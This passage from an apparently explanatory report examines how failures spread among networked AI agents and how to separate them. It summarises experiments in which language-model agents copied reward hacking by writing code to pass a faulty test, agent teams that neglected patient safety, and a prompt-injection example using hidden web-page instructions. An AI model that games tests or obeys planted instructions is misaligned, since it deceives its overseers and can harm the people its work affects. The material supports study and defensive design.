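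They advise linking accurate agents densely and error-prone ones sparsely. This is more useful than a single target for the number of links, but it requires knowing beforehand which agents are accurate. It could also backfire if a trusted agent starts making errors, since its many links would make it a hub for spreading them.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can pass on cheating as well as false facts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents in all, on whether agents copy one another's cheating. Most used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and was told not to work around the tests. Agents could act honestly by submitting the correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the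 wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. Since all the agents had the same instructions in that first round, cutting the links between them would not have prevented these cheats.

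Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, which helps identify the spreading rule. The last column below shows what a contact rule would predict if each cheat had an independent chance of persuading the agent.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three | Three, if each acted independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
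| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

Seeing a single cheat caused most of the rise in cheating, which does not fit a threshold rule that requires several neighbours to cheat. Further cheats added less than independent contacts would, perhaps because some agents resist however many examples they see. A firebreak that hides only some of the cheats therefore achieves little. With gpt-5.6-terra, hiding two of three accepted cheats would lower the cheating rate only from 68% to 58%, while hiding all three would lower it to 17%.

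Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see its six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. No code carried a label. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

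The planted cheater did not cause all of this. Each network had 191 other agents, so 11% is about 21 agents, but the cheater had only six neighbours. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty. The gap between 44% and 2% may therefore partly reflect conditions that neighbours shared. The task also matters, since all 3,055 agents given a second problem followed the rule. The strongest evidence of copying comes from the smaller experiments, in which Vaid placed the cheat in the record and changed one feature at a time.

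Cheating spread to 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when neighbours were also linked to one another. A contact rule would produce this pattern, because links within a close group often lead to agents already exposed. But the experiment had little statistical power to detect such a difference. Vaid also compared two layouts with the same number of links and did not test the effect of removing any.

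Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that then saw it cheated. As with the claim filter when its blocking step was off, the failure could still spread after the system had detected it. Vaid proposes testing whether actually cutting the link, by deleting rejected cheats from the record, stops the spread.

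Another experiment tested something close to such a cut. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record the first time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Replacing the agent and its conversation history therefore removed most of the carry-over, even though the notes were passed on.

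Links to honest agents could also protect the others, which a pure contact rule ignores. In the 256-agent networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12%, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. In small teams with a cheat in the record, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did after the same warning if the record marked it as accepted. An operator who isolates agents to stop cheating would also block these warnings, so it matters which messages a cut stops and whether the warning arrives before the system accepts the cheat.

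The choice of model made the largest difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A network of such agents would not have needed a firebreak against this failure. These results do not establish a general ranking of models, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

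### Roles as well as links

A group of agents can also fail without any error spreading, when each agent assumes that a problem is another's responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), using five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview. One manager agent divided a software project among eight coding agents, which shared a folder but had no direct links to one another. In one task, the team built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions told the team to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs below a level that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

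Programs built by teams of Mythos Preview agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single Mythos Preview agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two other models. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

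Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice the harm, and to try to fix it when they did notice. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. On the recommender they accounted for only 16%, so diffusion of responsibility explains much less there.

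They then changed the team in several ways. The table shows gains in safety score over the original team, in percentage points, across all five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles free of misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
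| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead worked well on the sepsis task but hardly at all on the recommender. Combining a lead with a document was the most reliable approach. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were dedicated agents, fellow coders or the manager, and even when they had instructions to look for safety problems.

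The group chat is the only change in the table that mainly adds links, and its effect varied greatly. On the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. Being able to talk to one another was evidently not enough for some models. The safety lead alone was responsible for making sure the whole program was safe, and was allowed to change any file to do so.

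Each coder in the original team was confined to one part of the program and could not message the others, which is the kind of separation a firebreak creates. The harm arose where the parts met, and nobody had the job of checking there. Limiting links to contain errors can therefore create a need for someone to check how the parts fit together. However, no one removed links to study this failure, and no spreading rule describes it.

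The safety lead can change every file, so its mistakes could spread to every part of the program as easily as those of the hub in LangGraph. All the agents in these experiments were working towards the shared goal, so the results do not show what happens when the safety lead itself goes wrong.

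## Deployed AI systems: which links exist and which can be cut

The agents in the experiments mostly affected one another through messages and shared records. Deployed agents also share accounts and software tools, depend on a handful of companies that run the underlying models, and may trade in the same markets. News reports and status pages document failures at model providers fairly well, but there is little public evidence on the other links.

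### The links and their cuts

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of linked agents. An agent that processes new staff has to coordinate with agents that grant access to computer systems and agents that set up pay. If the first agent records the wrong job title, the others may grant the wrong access and pay the wrong salary. Blocking the messages between them would stop the error from spreading, but a person would then have to pass on the details of every new employee.

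The main links, and the ways to cut them, are:

| Link | How failure spreads | Available cut | What the cut costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Contact: one false claim can mislead each reader | Block the channel or hold back suspect messages | Lost results and corrections |
| Shared memory and files | Contact, including to agents that start work later | Give each task its own memory and delete bad entries | Agents repeat work others have done |
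| Tools and credentials | Contact: one misused login exposes everything it opens | Revoke the credentials, or limit spending and requests | Legitimate work stops or slows |
| Model provider (outage) | Common cause for its customers, then load shift if they move to rivals | Switch to a second provider | Paying for and testing a spare |
| The model itself (shared flaw) | Common cause | Use different models for different agents | More testing, and perhaps a weaker model |
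| Markets where agents trade | Threshold: falling prices push more agents past their selling limits | Pause trading or limit the size of positions | Missed trades, and perhaps a rush before the pause |

Experiments support the contact rule for messages and shared records. The other rules are judgements based on how each link works.

A credential is a password or digital key that lets a program use a service. Revoking one closes every path that depends on it, so the operator does not need to know which agents were using it or why. Cutting off an agent's messages is less thorough if the agent has already written a bad entry to shared memory, because other agents can still read it. Jing and colleagues note that shared memory makes restoring a group of agents to a sound state much harder than restoring a single agent.

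Spending limits leave the link in place but restrict how much can cross it, as keeping loans small does between pairs of banks. An agent with a daily limit of $500 can waste at most $500 before someone checks its orders the next morning. But if 200 agents share a fault, they can waste $100,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. A joint limit of $5,000 would prevent that, but a few faulty agents could then use up the other agents' budget. A company may therefore need both kinds of limit.

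### Errors that pass between deployed agents

There seems to be no well-documented public case in which one deployed agent's error set off a chain of failures across several others. No one seems to have traced a market crash to agents built on language models either. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a wrong invoice or a faulty program looks like an ordinary mistake to outsiders, and companies rarely publish the messages that led to it.

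The nearest case involving credentials was an attack by humans, who in August 2025 used digital keys stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers copied data from many companies' accounts with the software firm Salesforce over about ten days. Salesforce and Drift's owner, Salesloft, then revoked all of the chatbot's keys to Salesforce, which closed that route but also disconnected customers whose data the attackers had not touched. Drift was the hub of a star network, so one theft exposed hundreds of companies that had no direct link to one another.

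The best precedent in markets comes from simpler trading programs. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that automated traders had been rapidly passing futures contracts on the S&P 500 index back and forth. An automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in those contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

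The pause seems to have helped because it gave buyers time to return. But it covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. A pause for trading agents could fail in the same way if they can keep selling in a related market.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

Three large AI services had problems on the same morning. The times below come mainly from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Codex is OpenAI's coding tool.

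| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure problem |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | About 17:05 | An outage at its data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 14:43 | 15:17 for the first fault, 16:15 for later errors | A routing error |

The Memphis outage may also have affected Claude. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, and Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed. Claude's errors began seven minutes before Grok's, but they could still share a cause, since two companies may notice the same fault at different times. If the Memphis outage caused both, cutting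 links between Claude and Grok would not have helped, and each would have needed spare capacity elsewhere.

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's problems on a routing error. Some people suggested that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT's problems began 80 minutes after Claude's, but nothing published shows that extra traffic caused the routing error.

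Only one company publicly blamed its disruption that day on another provider's failure. According to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, the coding tool Cursor attributed its problems to Grok and Claude. Cursor uses models from several providers, but this did not fully protect it.

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that three services had problems at once for 93 minutes, a long overlap to explain by chance. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' own 90-day uptime figures as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. If their outages were independent, the two would be down together for about three minutes in 90 days, and would take about eight years to accumulate 93 minutes of shared downtime.

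The overlap is only weak evidence of a shared cause. Outages last for hours, so unrelated outages can overlap for a long time, and the 93 minutes include times when many users still had access. One morning is also too little data to estimate how often providers fail together.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in language-model services at Microsoft. A customer who chooses two providers for their different models may still lose both at once if they depend on the same data centre.

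### Users who switch providers

When an AI provider fails, its users could move to another provider and overload it, just as load from a failed power line shifts to other lines and can overload them. This is an inference from power grids, and the evidence from AI services is mixed.

Suppose three providers each handle 100 units of traffic and have capacity for 120. If one fails and its users switch evenly to the other two, both reach capacity when 40% of those users have switched. Any further switching overloads them.

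Something like this may have happened in June 2024, when ChatGPT was down and the AI search service Perplexity displayed an over-capacity message. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* attributes this to a surge in requests. When ChatGPT failed in April 2026, however, Gemini and Claude saw only minor increases in traffic and most other services stayed stable, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*.

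Claude's outage of 2 March 2026 is harder to interpret. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* reports that Anthropic blamed "unprecedented demand". Some users were leaving ChatGPT at the time, in protest at an OpenAI defence contract rather than because of a failure at OpenAI. StatusGator's *Did ChatGPT take down Claude?* (2026) points out that no public evidence confirms that these newcomers caused the outage, and that Claude had been unreliable for weeks.

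Unlike a power line, a provider can protect itself from overload by refusing requests above a set rate. This works like load shedding, but refused programs usually try again. In *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), 100 test conversations lost their main provider at once and moved to a free Gemini account that accepted 15 requests per minute. Each refused conversation tried again after exactly two seconds. At that rate, 100 conversations send 3,000 requests per minute, 200 times the limit. The retries kept the account locked, and the software that managed the switch eventually crashed.

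Pandey and Singh responded by making each conversation wait longer after every refusal, with a random extra delay so that the retries did not all arrive together. This prevents the synchronised waves but does not add capacity, so at 15 requests per minute, 100 conversations still need almost seven minutes to get one answer each. They also chose a different backup provider for their final tests, so those tests do not show that better timing alone would have been enough.

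The test exhausted one customer's allowance, not Gemini's capacity, so it shows how a company can lose its backup even when the backup provider is working normally. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes the same problem with 100 agents, but in such similar terms that it is probably not independent evidence.

### Limits that people can see coming

Money market funds suggest a second danger. If users know that access will stop when a shared allowance runs low, they may rush to use it first. No AI provider seems to have reported this happening, so it too is an inference.

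Suppose 20 agents share a limit of 1,000 requests per hour and normally make 40 each, or 800 in total. If they are instructed to work ahead whenever requests might run out, and each makes 60, they will try to make 1,200 and hit the limit, which they would not have done in normal use. Copies of one model may well react to the same warning in the same way.

Giving each agent a separate allowance removes most of the incentive to rush, because no agent gains by acting before the others. Revoking a single agent's credentials for misuse also gives the rest little reason to hurry. A cut that depends on the group's total use is riskier, especially if access stays blocked for a long time.

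### Whether the separated part can run alone

Areas cut off from the rest of a power grid survived when they had enough generation or could shed load in time. By analogy, a company that leaves its main AI provider needs a backup that can handle its essential work. This third inference is based partly on direct evidence.

A backup needs a record of what the agents were doing, as well as enough capacity. Pandey and Singh tested this with 750 simulated failures, in which a conversation moved from an OpenAI model to a Claude model just as the user asked about something mentioned earlier. The Claude model answered correctly 744 times when the software passed on the full conversation, and never when it passed on only the last message.

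The comparison makes existing software look worse than it probably is. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, whose product switches between providers. They present the version that discards the history as the industry standard, but they also say that existing products resend the same request, which normally includes the history. The test is still a reason to check what a backup receives, but it covered short conversations, not agents halfway through changing files or making payments.

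Ticong suggests that companies temporarily remove their main model and check whether staff can complete the same task without new permissions or help from engineers. This can reveal missing logins and incompatible software before a real outage. A test run when demand is low will not show whether the backup can cope when thousands of other customers need it too, so a company with essential work may have to reserve capacity and pay for it all year.

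Some work can also stop safely. If a company's agents summarise documents and approve urgent hospital orders, the company might need backup staff only for the orders.

### Proposals for separating agents

Jing and colleagues want designers to build separation into agent systems instead of relying on written instructions to the model. They distinguish five boundaries: those between an agent and its user, its tools, the actions it carries out, other agents, and outside content such as web pages. For each connection, the designer specifies whom to trust, what authority a message carries, what the recipient may do, and which stored information it may use or change. A failure begins only when something that crosses a boundary exceeds those limits.

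For example, a web page might contain hidden instructions to send out a customer list. If an agent treats them as a command, the separation between the system and outside content has already failed, even if the damage occurs later, when another agent sends the list. Tracing the failure to this first breach shows where a cut would have prevented every later step. Cutting the second agent's access to email would have stopped only the sending.

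Jing and colleagues suggest that separate memories and limited permissions may stay effective longer than general filters on what agents read. They base this on a review of other work and did not test the two approaches against each other. The suggestion is plausible, at least for permissions. A filter has to detect each harmful text, which may change as agents summarise and forward it, while a missing permission blocks the action whatever the text contains. They also note that research on separating agents from one another is less developed than research on attacks by users.

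An operator can in principle cut any link within one company. Reid and colleagues limit their analysis to this case, and warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They recommend moving from simulations to real use in steps, each with more exposure to possible harm than the last.

Agents with different owners are harder to separate, because no single operator controls all the links or knows where they lead. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and co-authors for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes between failures to coordinate, conflict, and unwanted cooperation, such as two companies' pricing agents keeping prices high. It lists network effects and unstable feedback between agents among the factors that increase risk. A firebreak meant to contain errors would not necessarily prevent agents from settling on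 high prices, since each can watch the other's public prices.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev and co-authors, 2025) applies the idea of separation to whole markets. It classifies agent economies by whether people design them or they emerge on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily their effects reach the human economy. Tomašev and co-authors think the present course leads to a large, unplanned and highly permeable agent economy. They see benefits in coordination on that scale, but also a risk of economic crises and greater inequality.

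A fully sealed agent market would be a standing firebreak, but agents could not use it to buy goods or services for anyone outside. A partial barrier might limit how much money can leave the market each day. As with loans between banks, losses outside would then depend on how large that limit was relative to what outside people and companies could afford to lose. A daily limit known in advance could also start a rush to withdraw.

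Financial authorities have focused on shared causes of failure. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from major economies, warned about dependence on a few technology suppliers and about AI models that lead many investors to act alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised similar concerns in April 2025, and added that trading models might learn to profit from market stress and act in ways that make it more likely. Both bodies were warning about possible events rather than reporting losses that had already occurred.

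### Objections and replies

Many agents run on the same few models, and copies of one model can make the same mistake without communicating. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. Cutting links between the agents does not prevent it, so critics can fairly say that a well-separated group may only appear safe.

Using different models helps partly. Suppose 100 agents run on one model that has a 1% chance each month of a flaw that disables them all. If half of them move to a second model with the same, independent risk, the chance of losing at least half roughly doubles to 2%, but the chance of losing all of them falls from 1% to 0.01%. The expected loss is still one agent per month, so the split is worthwhile only if losing all 100 agents at once is more than twice as bad as losing half. The gain is also smaller if the two models learnt the same errors from similar data. Separation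 and spending limits can still contain the damage that flawed agents cause.

A second objection is that cutting a link blocks corrections as well as errors, including warnings like those the honest agents sent in the experiments on cheating. But an operator can take away an agent's power to spend money or change files and still let it report problems to a person. That person should check the report rather than treat it as an instruction, since a faulty agent can also send false warnings.

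The hardest objection to answer is that agents can form links nobody mapped. Two agents that cannot exchange messages might still affect each other through a shared web page, calendar or list of customer complaints. The software around them can also create links by accident. In an early version of Pandey and Singh's test, 100 simultaneous conversations shared one store of past messages, and parts of one conversation ended up in others. Only about 28% of answers used the right context until Pandey and Singh gave each conversation its own copy of the store.

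Software has an advantage over a forest because an operator can block all connections by default and allow only those on a list. An unforeseen link works only if it runs through something on the list. This protection is strong for an agent that can only read one database and weak for one that can browse the web, send email and run its own programs. Narrower permissions block more unforeseen links but also limit what the agent can do.

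Such a list covers only the links the operator controls. A company may not know which data centre its model provider rents, or whether its backup provider uses the same one. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro after the September outages that companies need to map dependencies below the level of the AI provider. To do so, they would need information the providers had not made public.
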